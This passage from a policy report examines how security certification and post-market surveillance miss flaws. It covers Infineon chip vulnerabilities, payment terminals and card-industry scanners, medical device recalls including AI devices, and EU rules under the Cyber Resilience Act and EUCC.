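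The 77 evaluations were probably not independent. If each had a separate 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 77 would miss it would be only about 2%. Either the chance was much smaller than 5%, or later evaluators relied heavily on earlier results. A long history of certificates for the same code is therefore weaker evidence of security than it looks.

The flaw was hard to find. Roche works for NinjaLab, a French company that specialises in testing such chips, and the project took two years, with long pauses. Roche noticed early on that the calculation time varied, but failed to exploit this and gave up in the summer of 2023 before trying again in 2024. An evaluator at one of the laboratories could have seen the same variation and reasonably judged it harmless.

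NinjaLab told Infineon and the French and German certification bodies in April 2024, and Infineon had a working fix by late July. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that BSI, the German body, then issued three new certificates for updated versions of Infineon's trusted platform modules, chips that protect a computer's start-up. Two of these date from October 2024, according to BSI's *Zertifizierte Produkte*, a list of certified products. BSI was still analysing other products, and heise online mentions no withdrawn certificates. (All this happened before the EU's current Common Criteria scheme replaced the German one.)

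The new certificates help people who buy the new versions. In most cases, as Roche points out, nobody can update the library on a chip already in use, so those devices remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

Researchers had found an even more dangerous flaw in an Infineon library seven years earlier. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, 2017) reported that the library generated private keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method, with far too little randomness. An attacker could work out a private key from the matching public key without having the device. The flaw, known as ROCA, had been present in devices certified under FIPS 140-2 and the Common Criteria since at least 2012, according to *ROCA*, a web page by CRoCS, the research group that found it. This looks like another case of weak testing, although a device's certification doesn't prove that evaluators examined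 how its library generated keys.

Estonia used the affected chips in its identity cards. On 3 November 2017 it blocked those cards and began issuing new digital certificates for them, anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports. These certificates are electronic credentials stored on the card, so replacing them protected cardholders but didn't change the chip's security certificate. Owners of other devices could check their own keys with tools the researchers had released, according to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017).

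### Payment terminals that failed their own requirements

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined two of the most widely used payment terminals in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. They bought two of each online for under $20 apiece. Both models had passed Visa's evaluation, which required a terminal to meet at least one of four conditions: defeating its tamper detection would cost over $25,000 per terminal, or adding a device to steal PINs would be detectable, would take more than ten hours, or would cost over $25,000.

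Neither terminal met any of the four conditions. With some practice, the researchers could use cheap everyday materials to attach a listening device within minutes and read card details and PINs as they passed between card and terminal. They repeated the attack on an Ingenico terminal in a London shop for a BBC programme, with the consent of the shop's owner and the journalist whose card they used.

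The requirements clearly covered this attack, so narrow scope doesn't explain the result. But part of the problem was the cards. British banks had chosen cheaper ones that didn't support encrypting the PIN on its way from the terminal, saving perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts. Drimer and colleagues doubted that any small, cheap terminal could protect an unencrypted connection. If they were right, an honest laboratory would have had to fail every terminal it received.

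The researchers asked whether the terminals would lose their approval. APACS, the British banks' trade association, refused to withdraw them. It considered the attack harder than the researchers claimed and pointed out that criminals had simpler methods.

The correspondence also showed that the Ingenico terminal had never received a Common Criteria certificate. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it for APACS, but no government certification body had checked the evaluation. APACS therefore called the terminal "Common Criteria evaluated". It would not name the laboratory or release its report. GCHQ, the British certification body, said it would object only if someone falsely called a product "certified".

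At least some experts missed the distinction. One of the three researchers had seen banks' expert witnesses rely in court on the claim that a terminal was "certified". Murdoch and colleagues add that banks cited certification in disputes with customers over fraudulent payments, often without disclosing the reports. False assurance could therefore cost customers money even if they had never read a certificate.

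### A shop with 35 deliberate flaws

These cases don't show how often certifiers miss flaws, because researchers went looking for products they could break. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) came closer to measuring this in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* by building a fake online shop with 35 planted security flaws. Online shops that take card payments must pass regular remote scans under rules from a council that the major card brands set up. Remote scanners could be expected to find 29 of the planted flaws, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those before it could pass.

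The team then ordered scans from six commercial services. After each scan, the team fixed only what the service required, and repeated this until the shop passed. The table gives the results for the 29 flaws within the scanners' scope. Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's equipment, so the two share a row.

| Service | Price | Approved by the council | Flaws found at first scan | Flaws left when the shop passed |
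|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

Even with the best scanner, seven flaws remained, and the rules required the shop to fix all of them. No service reported that the shop sent sensitive information without encryption, and none found either of two login flaws that let an attacker interfere with the shop's database. Some services also passed the shop despite finding serious flaws. Scanners 1, 4 and 6 each allowed seven of the flaws they had found to remain. Price was a poor guide to quality, since Scanner 1 cost six times as much as Scanner 4 for the same scanning.

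The other six flaws were outside the scope of any remote scan because they concerned how the shop stored card numbers, card security codes and passwords, which nobody can check from outside. Including these six, the shop still had 13 of its 35 flaws when certified with the best scanner and 31 with the worst. The council's rules cover storage through questionnaires, which small shops mostly fill in themselves, and through on-site audits for the largest merchants.

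The sample was only six services, and two weren't on the council's approved list, although the researchers had found shops using such services. The team also ran a lighter scan of 1,203 real online shops and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have made them fail. That suggests the problem extends beyond the fake shop, but the scan didn't compare certified shops with uncertified ones.

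### Who pays the laboratory

Under both FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses the laboratory and pays it. Murdoch and colleagues argue that vendors will prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Governments try to counter this by licensing laboratories and issuing the certificates themselves, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence. They also report that stricter laboratories complained of losing business because of their standards.

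Vendors still choose and pay the laboratories that evaluate their products. BSI (2025) explains in a certification report on an Infineon chip that the vendor or a distributor starts the process and that a recognised laboratory normally does the evaluation. Makers of medical devices in Europe, including breast implants, also choose and pay their assessors.

The case against vendor payment is plausible, but it rests on economic reasoning and the experience of people in the business. It doesn't show how many more flaws a laboratory would have found if somebody else had paid. Under the Orange Book, an older American scheme, the National Security Agency evaluated products itself, so vendors couldn't choose their evaluator. But a panellist at a workshop of the US National Academies said of C2, one of the scheme's ratings, that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't". Removing the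 conflict of interest evidently doesn't guarantee a useful rating.

Drimer and colleagues proposed paying outsiders to find flaws. For products the public has to rely on, they suggested a reward of $10,000 per flaw at one Common Criteria level and $100,000 at the next. The certification body would pay, which would give it a financial reason to discipline careless laboratories.

Such rewards might have exposed the terminals sooner. They would help with injection only if they also covered attacks outside the certificate's scope. PAD laboratories also have paying clients, which could make their tests of photos and masks too lenient. But even a completely independent laboratory following ISO/IEC 30107 would not attempt an injection.

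### Who wants a seal most

Sometimes certification fails because of who applies for it. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites displaying a privacy seal, a logo from a certifier of privacy practices, were less trustworthy than websites without one. The likely explanation is adverse selection. An untrustworthy site gains more from a seal than a well-known honest site does, so it has more reason to apply, and a lenient certifier approves it.

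Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 websites are dishonest. If 30% of the dishonest sites and 10% of the honest ones apply, the certifier receives 15 dishonest applicants and 95 honest ones. If it accepts everyone, about 14% of the sites with a seal are dishonest, compared with 4% of those without. The certifier would have to reject two-thirds of the dishonest applicants to make sites with a seal no more likely to be dishonest than those without. If it rejected nine out of ten, fewer than 2% of the sites with a seal would be dishonest.

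Adverse selection requires lenient checks and buyers who can't tell a lenient certifier from a strict one. It can occur without an attack outside the scope or a technical mistake by a laboratory. Some of the same conditions existed in payment-card scanning. Vaas (2007), in *Security Experts*, reported complaints that some merchants wanted to pass as cheaply and easily as possible. Some scanning companies' terms forbade customers to publish comparative results, so Rahaman and colleagues kept the companies' names secret. Shop owners can learn from their paper that the services differ greatly, but not which ones to avoid.

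Nothing in the known injection cases suggests that vendors with weak injection defences are especially keen to obtain PAD certificates.

### Are certified products still safer?

Despite these failures, a defender of certification can argue that uncertified products would have done worse. The scanner experiment partly supports this, because passing a scan always required repairs, which removed between 4 and 22 of the 29 flaws within scope. The IBM 4758's tamper protection held, and Drimer and colleagues found that both payment terminals protected the banks' and merchants' own keys fairly well. Roche advises people to keep using the affected login tokens because they still protect against fake websites that steal passwords, a much more common danger than someone opening the token to copy it.

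Data breaches also provide some evidence. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report* (2017) states that none of the organisations it investigated after a theft of card data fully complied with the card industry's standard at the time of the investigation. For comparison, companies that failed Verizon's interim assessment in 2016 lacked 13.0% of the required controls on average, while the average across all companies was 5.8%. If companies that passed lacked none, about 45% must have failed. All of the breached organisations fell short, which is more than one would expect if compliance made no difference.

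The comparison is still weak. Investigators probably look harder for faults after a theft than assessors do during a routine visit, and Verizon sells such assessments. The figure also measures actual compliance, which is different from holding a certificate. The retailer Target, for example, counted as compliant in 2013 when it leaked the details of 40 million payment cards.

Simple counts of publicly recorded software vulnerabilities could be misleadingly low or high for certified products. The flaw that Roche found in Infineon's certified chips was there for 14 years, during which it would have added nothing to their count. Products that claim high security also attract skilled researchers, so more of their flaws may be found. A fairer comparison would match certified and uncertified products of the same type and age, and give the same testers equal time with each.

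Even if certified products clearly performed better, their advantage would apply mainly to the attacks that the laboratories tested. A vendor that pays for PAD tests may also take injection seriously, or it may treat the PAD certificate as enough and spend nothing more. Adding some uncertified products to the paired test of twenty certified face-check products proposed earlier could help show whether certified products also resist injection better.

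## Medical devices: what surveillance after sale catches and misses

Medical device regulators expect tests before sale to miss some harms. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* explains that trials enrol fairly small groups of selected patients under controlled conditions, so new problems can appear once a device reaches a wider population. If a device seriously harms one patient in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that a trial of 300 people will include no cases. Once 100,000 people have used the device, about 100 will have been seriously harmed. Regulators therefore require manufacturers to keep collecting evidence after sale, under rules developed over decades.

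### What a manufacturer must do after the sale

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires each manufacturer to write a surveillance plan and keep it with the device's technical documents. Article 83, reproduced in MedDeviceGuide's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, requires a system, proportionate to the device's risk, for actively gathering and analysing data rather than just waiting for complaints.

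The manufacturer of a medium- or high-risk device also writes periodic safety reports, at least yearly for the two highest risk classes and every two years for the class below. In each report, the manufacturer must weigh the device's benefits against its risks, give the sales volume, and estimate how many people use the device.

Manufacturers can't wait for the next periodic report to disclose serious incidents, which are events that led, or might have led, to a death or a serious decline in someone's health. A manufacturer that thinks its device may have caused one must report it immediately, and at most 15 days after learning of it, according to the text in Medical Device HQ's *MDR Article 87*. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious threat to public health. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in certain minor incidents, even if none would need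 a report alone. If a device needs correcting, the manufacturer informs the authorities and sends users a field safety notice.

In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would probably cause either if it happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). They generally have 30 days to report, or five if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

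The word "recall" is misleading here because it covers correcting a product as well as removing it. A manufacturer can recall a device by updating its software while hospitals keep using it. Recalls are normally voluntary, but the FDA can order one if a company fails to act on a danger to health (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*).

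*The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) notes that the FDA can also order studies of high-risk devices already on sale, such as implanted heart devices. Since March 2023, a company applying to sell a device that can connect to the internet has also had to submit a plan for finding and fixing security vulnerabilities after sale, and to supply patches. Of all these duties, the cybersecurity rules come closest to the injection problem, because they are written for products that someone may be attacking.

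### Updating an AI device without a fresh clearance

A manufacturer can retrain an AI device many times a year, and filing a new FDA application for each significant change would be slow. The manufacturer can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan as part of that application. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can then make the changes described without another submission. The FDA first finalised this guidance in December 2024, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) reports.

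Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining every six months on images from new scanner models, provided that each version still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set. The company can send a new version straight to hospitals if it meets that threshold, but not if it falls short or is meant for a different use, such as finding tumours.

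A similar plan would help with products like the Iris ID device, whose software changed between its two tests, because a buyer would at least know which tests every new version had passed. But the plan permits changes without requiring a vendor to make one when a new attack appears. If the agreed tests contain only photos and masks, each version could pass them and still be vulnerable to injection attacks.

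### How many AI devices have manufacturers recalled?

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 matched the FDA's list of AI devices to its recall records. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) searched the recall database in November 2024 and counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed each device from authorisation until its recall or the end of August 2024. Chen and colleagues compared the causes of AI device recalls with those of other devices.

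| Study | AI devices | Devices recalled | Recall events | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 | 43% of events within a year of clearance |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Not given | Median of 458 days to recall |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | Not given | 162 | Not given |

The three samples overlap heavily, so they cover mostly the same devices. About 43% of the recalls happened in a device's first year, roughly double the proportion for all devices cleared by the same route. Lee and colleagues estimate that manufacturers recalled 3.4% of all AI devices within one year and 8.2% within five.

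The median of 458 days probably makes recalls look quicker than they are, because it leaves out later recalls. A device authorised in 2023 counts only if it was recalled within about 20 months. Recalls also take a long time to finish. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

Chen and colleagues found that manufacturers blamed software design for 42% of AI device recalls, compared with 7% of recalls for all devices cleared by the same route. Another 23% were still under investigation. A design fault is usually present when the device is sold, so many of these recalls resemble the flaw in Infineon's chips more than an attack that becomes cheaper to carry out after the test.

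### Does missing clinical evidence predict a recall?

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The route doesn't require a new trial on patients. Of 1,357 cleared AI devices, only three had been tested for whether they improved patients' outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

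Lee and colleagues classified each device using its public FDA summary. After adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

The raw figures from Ren and colleagues show the same pattern. Manufacturers recalled 17 of 218 devices without a clinical study (7.8%) and 13 of 505 devices with one (2.6%). But the gap shrinks when the statistical model adjusts for other differences. For a typical radiology product that combines software and hardware, the model gave a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, though both estimates are very uncertain.

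The study's headline finding concerns a third group, 180 devices for which information about clinical studies was missing. Their estimated risk of recall was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the 95% credible interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. Ren and colleagues count this as evidence of higher risk because they use a lenient threshold of 80% probability.

Hardware explains part of the pattern. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device but only 2.1% of standalone software. A scanner can fail because of a faulty cable, which a clinical study of its algorithm would not prevent. The "yes" category is also weaker than it sounds. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that only four of the 13 recalled devices with a reported clinical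 study gave details of the study's design.

The link between thin evidence and recalls is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain. Recall counts also depend on who is looking for faults. In the study by Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too fast. Another possible explanation is that these companies' devices are in more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault.

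### What the adverse event reports leave out

Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices published by regulators in 18 European countries. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found nothing in either source. Some reports may have used a different product name, but the result suggests that many recalls don't begin with a public report. They may begin with a manufacturer's own tests or a complaint that was never made public. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* provides similar evidence. Of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023, 5.8% had a recall, but only 5.2% had any reported adverse event.

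The reports that do exist are often of little use. Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and about a third gave no date. The paper reports that 73% didn't record whether the reporter was a health professional, although its own counts come to 65%. Both figures are well above the 43% for medical devices in general.

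The categories were unreliable too. The database contained two reports of deaths, both among users of the glucose monitor, and neither report attributed the death to the device. In another case, a heart test wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer filed this as an injury, then found that an analyst had made the mistake and the software had worked properly.

The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. Many of the glucose monitor's 275 reports described user mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. A remote patient monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

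Even a large increase in reports can be hard to interpret. In one surgical navigation system's first three years or so on the market, there were seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After its maker added AI, the FDA received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters investigation reprinted by Tuoi Tre News. The reports are unconfirmed, and without the number of operations, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from AI rather than wider use or closer attention.

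Many reports are also late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined reports on all kinds of devices. Of more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022, manufacturers filed 13.6% late, and over two-thirds of those came more than six months after the company knew of the event, according to a summary of the study in Becker's Hospital Review, *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*. The "1 in 3" in that headline also includes reports with missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers filed 54.8% of the late reports, according to TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns*, so a regulator could fix much of the problem by pursuing a few companies.

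Some failures would stay hidden even if every report were complete and on time. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single patient's outcome can show that the software is wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. The fault appears only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the outcomes, and the reporting system has no category for it. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every three months on changes in training data and conditions of use.

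### How much harm goes unreported?

Drugs have a longer record than AI devices. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that 71 of 222 new drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 (32%) later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a public FDA safety notice. Only three drugs were withdrawn. For the affected drugs, the first of these actions came a median of just over four years after approval.

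The FDA had authorised 950 AI medical devices by August 2024 and more than 1,600 by December 2026, according to Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*. About two in five have therefore been on sale for less than two and a half years, so their faults have had less time to appear.

Even a long record captures only some of the harm. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study searched intensively for drug reactions, for example in hospital records, and checked how many reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported to it. For studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

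If 94% of reactions go unreported, 60 reports would represent 1,000 reactions. But multiplying every count by 17 would be a mistake, because the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98% across the middle half of the studies. Over that range, 60 reports could represent anywhere from about 330 to 3,000 reactions.

Newer reviews don't replace the 94% figure. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, studied why health workers don't report, including what they know and believe about reporting. For devices, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of about 5,000 health workers. Roughly 45% had come across a harmful event involving a device, and 17% had ever reported one. If everyone in the 17% also belongs to the 45%, more than six in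 ten of those who had seen such an event had never reported any. Results varied greatly between surveys, and the two percentages come from slightly different sets of surveys.

These rates come from a field where reporting rarely harms the reporter and the victim usually wants an explanation. Banks have more reason not to report incidents, so their reporting is unlikely to be better.

### Eight announced visits to a breast implant factory

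Periodic audits could catch problems that reports miss, but they failed to do so at the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). In the EU, organisations designated by member states, called notified bodies, assess medical devices as third parties. PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system for making implants with medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled many of them with cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, each time by appointment, and PIP staff hid the evidence.

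French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptured implants. By then about 300,000 women had received the implants. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the old law to make surprise visits, test implants or examine a company's purchase records, although they had to act on signs of a breach. The current regulation requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

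The PIP case is the closest parallel to identity fraud in medical history because the company was hiding the problem. The audits failed for that reason, and implant ruptures exposed the company.

### What reopens a device's approval

European device certificates expire after five years at most, and notified bodies audit the manufacturer every year. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would generally remove the time limit unless the notified body could justify one, but would keep periodic reviews, according to a British government summary, *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*. It was still a proposal in March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). US clearances don't expire, but Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that would lapse if the manufacturer didn't supply confirming data. In both systems, incidents and significant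 changes to the product can prompt a new review, but a change in a hospital's patients often won't, even though it can make an AI device less accurate.

Patients, doctors and hospitals can see individual injuries, but only someone with results from many patients can see a pattern like the 80% predictions. The FDA is now paying for analysis of such results. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), an American healthcare safety non-profit, announced a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use. According to Yesil, ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. Hospitals can join until March 2027, so the results will not come soon. Monitoring of generative AI devices is even less settled, and FDA (2026) asked the public for ideas in August.

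The duty to act falls mainly on the manufacturer. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but reporting a fault doesn't stop anyone from using the device. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker of ECRI has urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. Banks that buy face checks could ask the same questions before signing a contract.

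A European notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate. An American recall doesn't by itself cancel a device's clearance, and a buyer may struggle to connect the recall to the clearance. *FDA AI Search* (Kavishwar and Lotter, 2026) describes a search tool built because the FDA's database of AI devices held little detail and its summaries were unsearchable PDFs. The European and American systems still do more than the Iris ID letter, which comes with no monitoring.

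### Patients come back, but fraudsters don't

Surveillance of medical devices after sale depends heavily on injured people seeking help. A patient whose glucose monitor gives a false reading may fall ill and see a doctor, and neither of them has a reason to hide what happened. A fraudster who gets past a face check does have a reason to hide it, and the resulting approval looks ordinary.

The contrast is weaker for AI that reads scans, because a missed tumour also looks like a normal result and neither the patient nor the doctor suspects an error. But the disease usually becomes apparent later, and the hospital can then recheck the old scan. A bank may never find out that an approval was fraudulent.

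Diseases also don't change to avoid detection. A hospital that measures how many strokes its software misses this year can expect a similar figure next year, unless its patients or equipment change. Last year's error rate for a face check, however, may reflect attacks that criminals no longer use. Medical timescales would also be too slow for face checks. The median AI device recall came after 458 days, while in the earlier invented example, an attack became easy enough that a certified product failed after about seven weeks.

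A public warning about a fault in a face check could also help criminals, whereas a safety notice about a faulty heart monitor helps doctors and hurts nobody except perhaps the manufacturer. The face check's vendor would therefore have to warn its customers privately and fix the fault before publishing the details.

Several medical rules would still transfer well. Vendors could publish the number of checks alongside the number of attacks, as device manufacturers must report sales and user numbers. They could also report every confirmed injection, even if the bank lost no money, as manufacturers must report dangerous malfunctions even when nobody was hurt.

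The FDA's power to order a study may be the most useful rule to copy, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a victim. A regulator could tell 20 banks to recheck 3,000 randomly chosen approvals each, using better evidence than the original video. If one approval in 1,000 were fraudulent and the rechecks caught every case, the banks would find about 60 frauds among 60,000 customers, but they would also inconvenience about 59,940 honest customers. The result would place the true rate between roughly 0.8 and 1.3 per 1,000, a better estimate than any vendor's count of blocked attacks.

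## Cybersecurity laws that reopen an assessment when threats change

European legislators wrote several cybersecurity laws on the assumption that attackers change their methods. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software in general. The EU's Common Criteria scheme (EUCC) covers products that a laboratory has evaluated in depth. The EU's electronic identity law (eIDAS) covers digital identity wallets and the trust service providers that issue qualified certificates.

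### A 24-hour deadline for attacks under way

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). On 14 September, Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the website for filing these reports was live. No count of the first reports appears to be public.

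A manufacturer has 24 hours from learning that a vulnerability is being exploited to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The manufacturer sends the reports to a national cybersecurity response team and ENISA at the same time. It must also inform affected users, so a bank could learn from the vendor about an attack on its face check.

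The Act's other product rules apply from December 2027, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes. Manufacturers will then have to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period. This period must last at least five years, or the product's expected period of use if that is shorter, according to the text of the law on Springlex (2024).

Evidence of abuse triggers a report, so a vendor can't wait for an expiry date or the next software release. The manufacturer has the duty to act but may not be able to see the attack. The reporting duty also doesn't directly affect certificates or laboratories' confirmation letters.

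### Is a successful injection a "vulnerability"?

A vendor has to report an injection attack only if the attack exploits a vulnerability in its product. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system "without permission of the system's owner" (quoted in Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*).

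A vendor probably can't rely on the fraudster's permission as owner of the phone when the forged images go on to a server that belongs to the vendor or the bank, since neither agreed to the fraud.

Deciding what counts as a weakness in the product is harder. A programming error that lets another app replace the camera's images is a flaw however the law is read. If the product never had a defence against injection, the vendor could argue that it merely lacks a feature. The word "susceptibility" makes this argument weak, especially for a product sold for remote sign-up, where the attacker may control the phone.

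Detection errors are the most difficult case. If a detector stops 99 injections and misses one, the miss may be within the error rate the vendor already stated. But criminals have found a weakness they can use again if a new kind of forgery gets past the same detector six times out of ten. The Act sets no error rate to separate the two cases. Regulators could borrow the draft injection standard's rule that an attack counts once a laboratory can repeat it.

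Whether the Act applies also depends on the form of the product. The Act covers software and the remote processing it depends on, which would normally include a vendor's software kit inside a bank's phone app and the server behind it. A face check that runs only on a web page may count as a service and fall outside the Act, even though some researchers consider browsers more open to injection than phones. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on these questions.

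### Who watches a known weakness?

EUCC has applied since February 2025 and replaces the national Common Criteria schemes. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (European Commission, 2024) sets out its rules. Vendors can't certify themselves; a certification body issues each certificate for up to five years, or longer if the national authority agrees.

In the earlier invented example, nobody was required to check whether an attack known from the laboratory's test had become easy. Under EUCC, the vendor that holds the certificate would have to monitor such residual vulnerabilities. When it receives information about a possible vulnerability, it must analyse the impact and, where applicable, calculate how hard the attack is. If the attack has become easy enough to count at the certified level, the vendor must report this to the certification body and propose a fix. If no fix is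 possible, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

The vendor has an interest in deciding that nothing has changed, so the scheme adds outside checks. The certification body must monitor vulnerability information about the products it has certified, and national authorities must check at least 4% of certificates each year. The authorities choose by risk, so a product with publicly reported problems should be more likely to be checked than under random selection, which would give each certificate about an 18% chance over five years.

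A certification body can also order a re-assessment of a product that hasn't changed. The same laboratory reuses the results that still hold and focuses on what the new threats affect. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) clarified that if the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. But the rules set no threshold at which a change in threats makes a re-assessment compulsory. The vendor can ask for one, and the certification body may start a review for "justified reasons".

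The certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days while the vendor deals with a problem, and the national authority can extend the suspension to a maximum of one year. The vendor has to stop advertising the product as certified and tell buyers why the certificate was suspended, leaving out details that would create a security risk. ENISA shows on its website whether each certificate is in force, suspended, withdrawn or expired. A bank could quickly check a product's current status there, which it can't do with a PAD confirmation letter.

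EUCC is much weaker against an attack class that the evaluation left out, because the vendor's impact analysis has to refer to the evaluated product and the assurance stated in the certificate. If the security target for a face check covers only photos and masks, the certificate can stay in force after a successful injection attack, because the attack doesn't contradict it.

For excluded attacks, EUCC relies mainly on disclosure. Since the 2025 amendment, ENISA has had to publish each product's security target, and the public certification report must describe threats that the product doesn't counter "if deemed relevant" to potential users. Injection attacks are relevant to a bank that signs up customers remotely, but this condition still lets a certification body leave them out, and the buyer has to read the report.

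### The patched product is not the certified product

EUCC certificate holders promise that the products they sell under a certificate are "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory evaluated. Without that promise, a vendor could have a strong version certified and sell a weaker one. But the promise becomes a problem when somebody finds a flaw, because fixing the product makes it different from the one evaluated.

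Suppose a laboratory has certified version 3.0 of a face check, and the vendor then fixes a serious flaw in version 3.1, which the certificate doesn't cover. A public agency that may buy only certified products would have to choose the less secure version, and a vendor that expects to lose such customers by releasing the fix has a reason to delay it.

The ordinary EUCC procedure doesn't remove this dilemma. The certification body can handle minor changes, such as editorial ones, with a short maintenance report, but major changes require a re-evaluation. The European Commission lists fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change. The fixes that users need most can therefore take the longest to certify. This caution is justified because a hurried fix can introduce a new flaw or weaken another defence.

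A vendor can avoid part of the delay by having its patching procedure assessed during the original certification. How a later patch is treated then depends on what it changes.

| Patch | What the vendor must do | When customers can have it |
|---|---|---|
| Affects only functions outside the evaluated part | Report it to the certification body within five working days | At once |
| Makes a minor change planned in advance | Send it to the laboratory for review within five working days | At once |
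| Fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | Send it to the laboratory for re-evaluation within five working days | At once, while the re-evaluation goes on |
| Makes a major change to fix a newly found flaw without critical effects | Go through a review of the certificate | After the review, if the vendor wants to sell it as certified |

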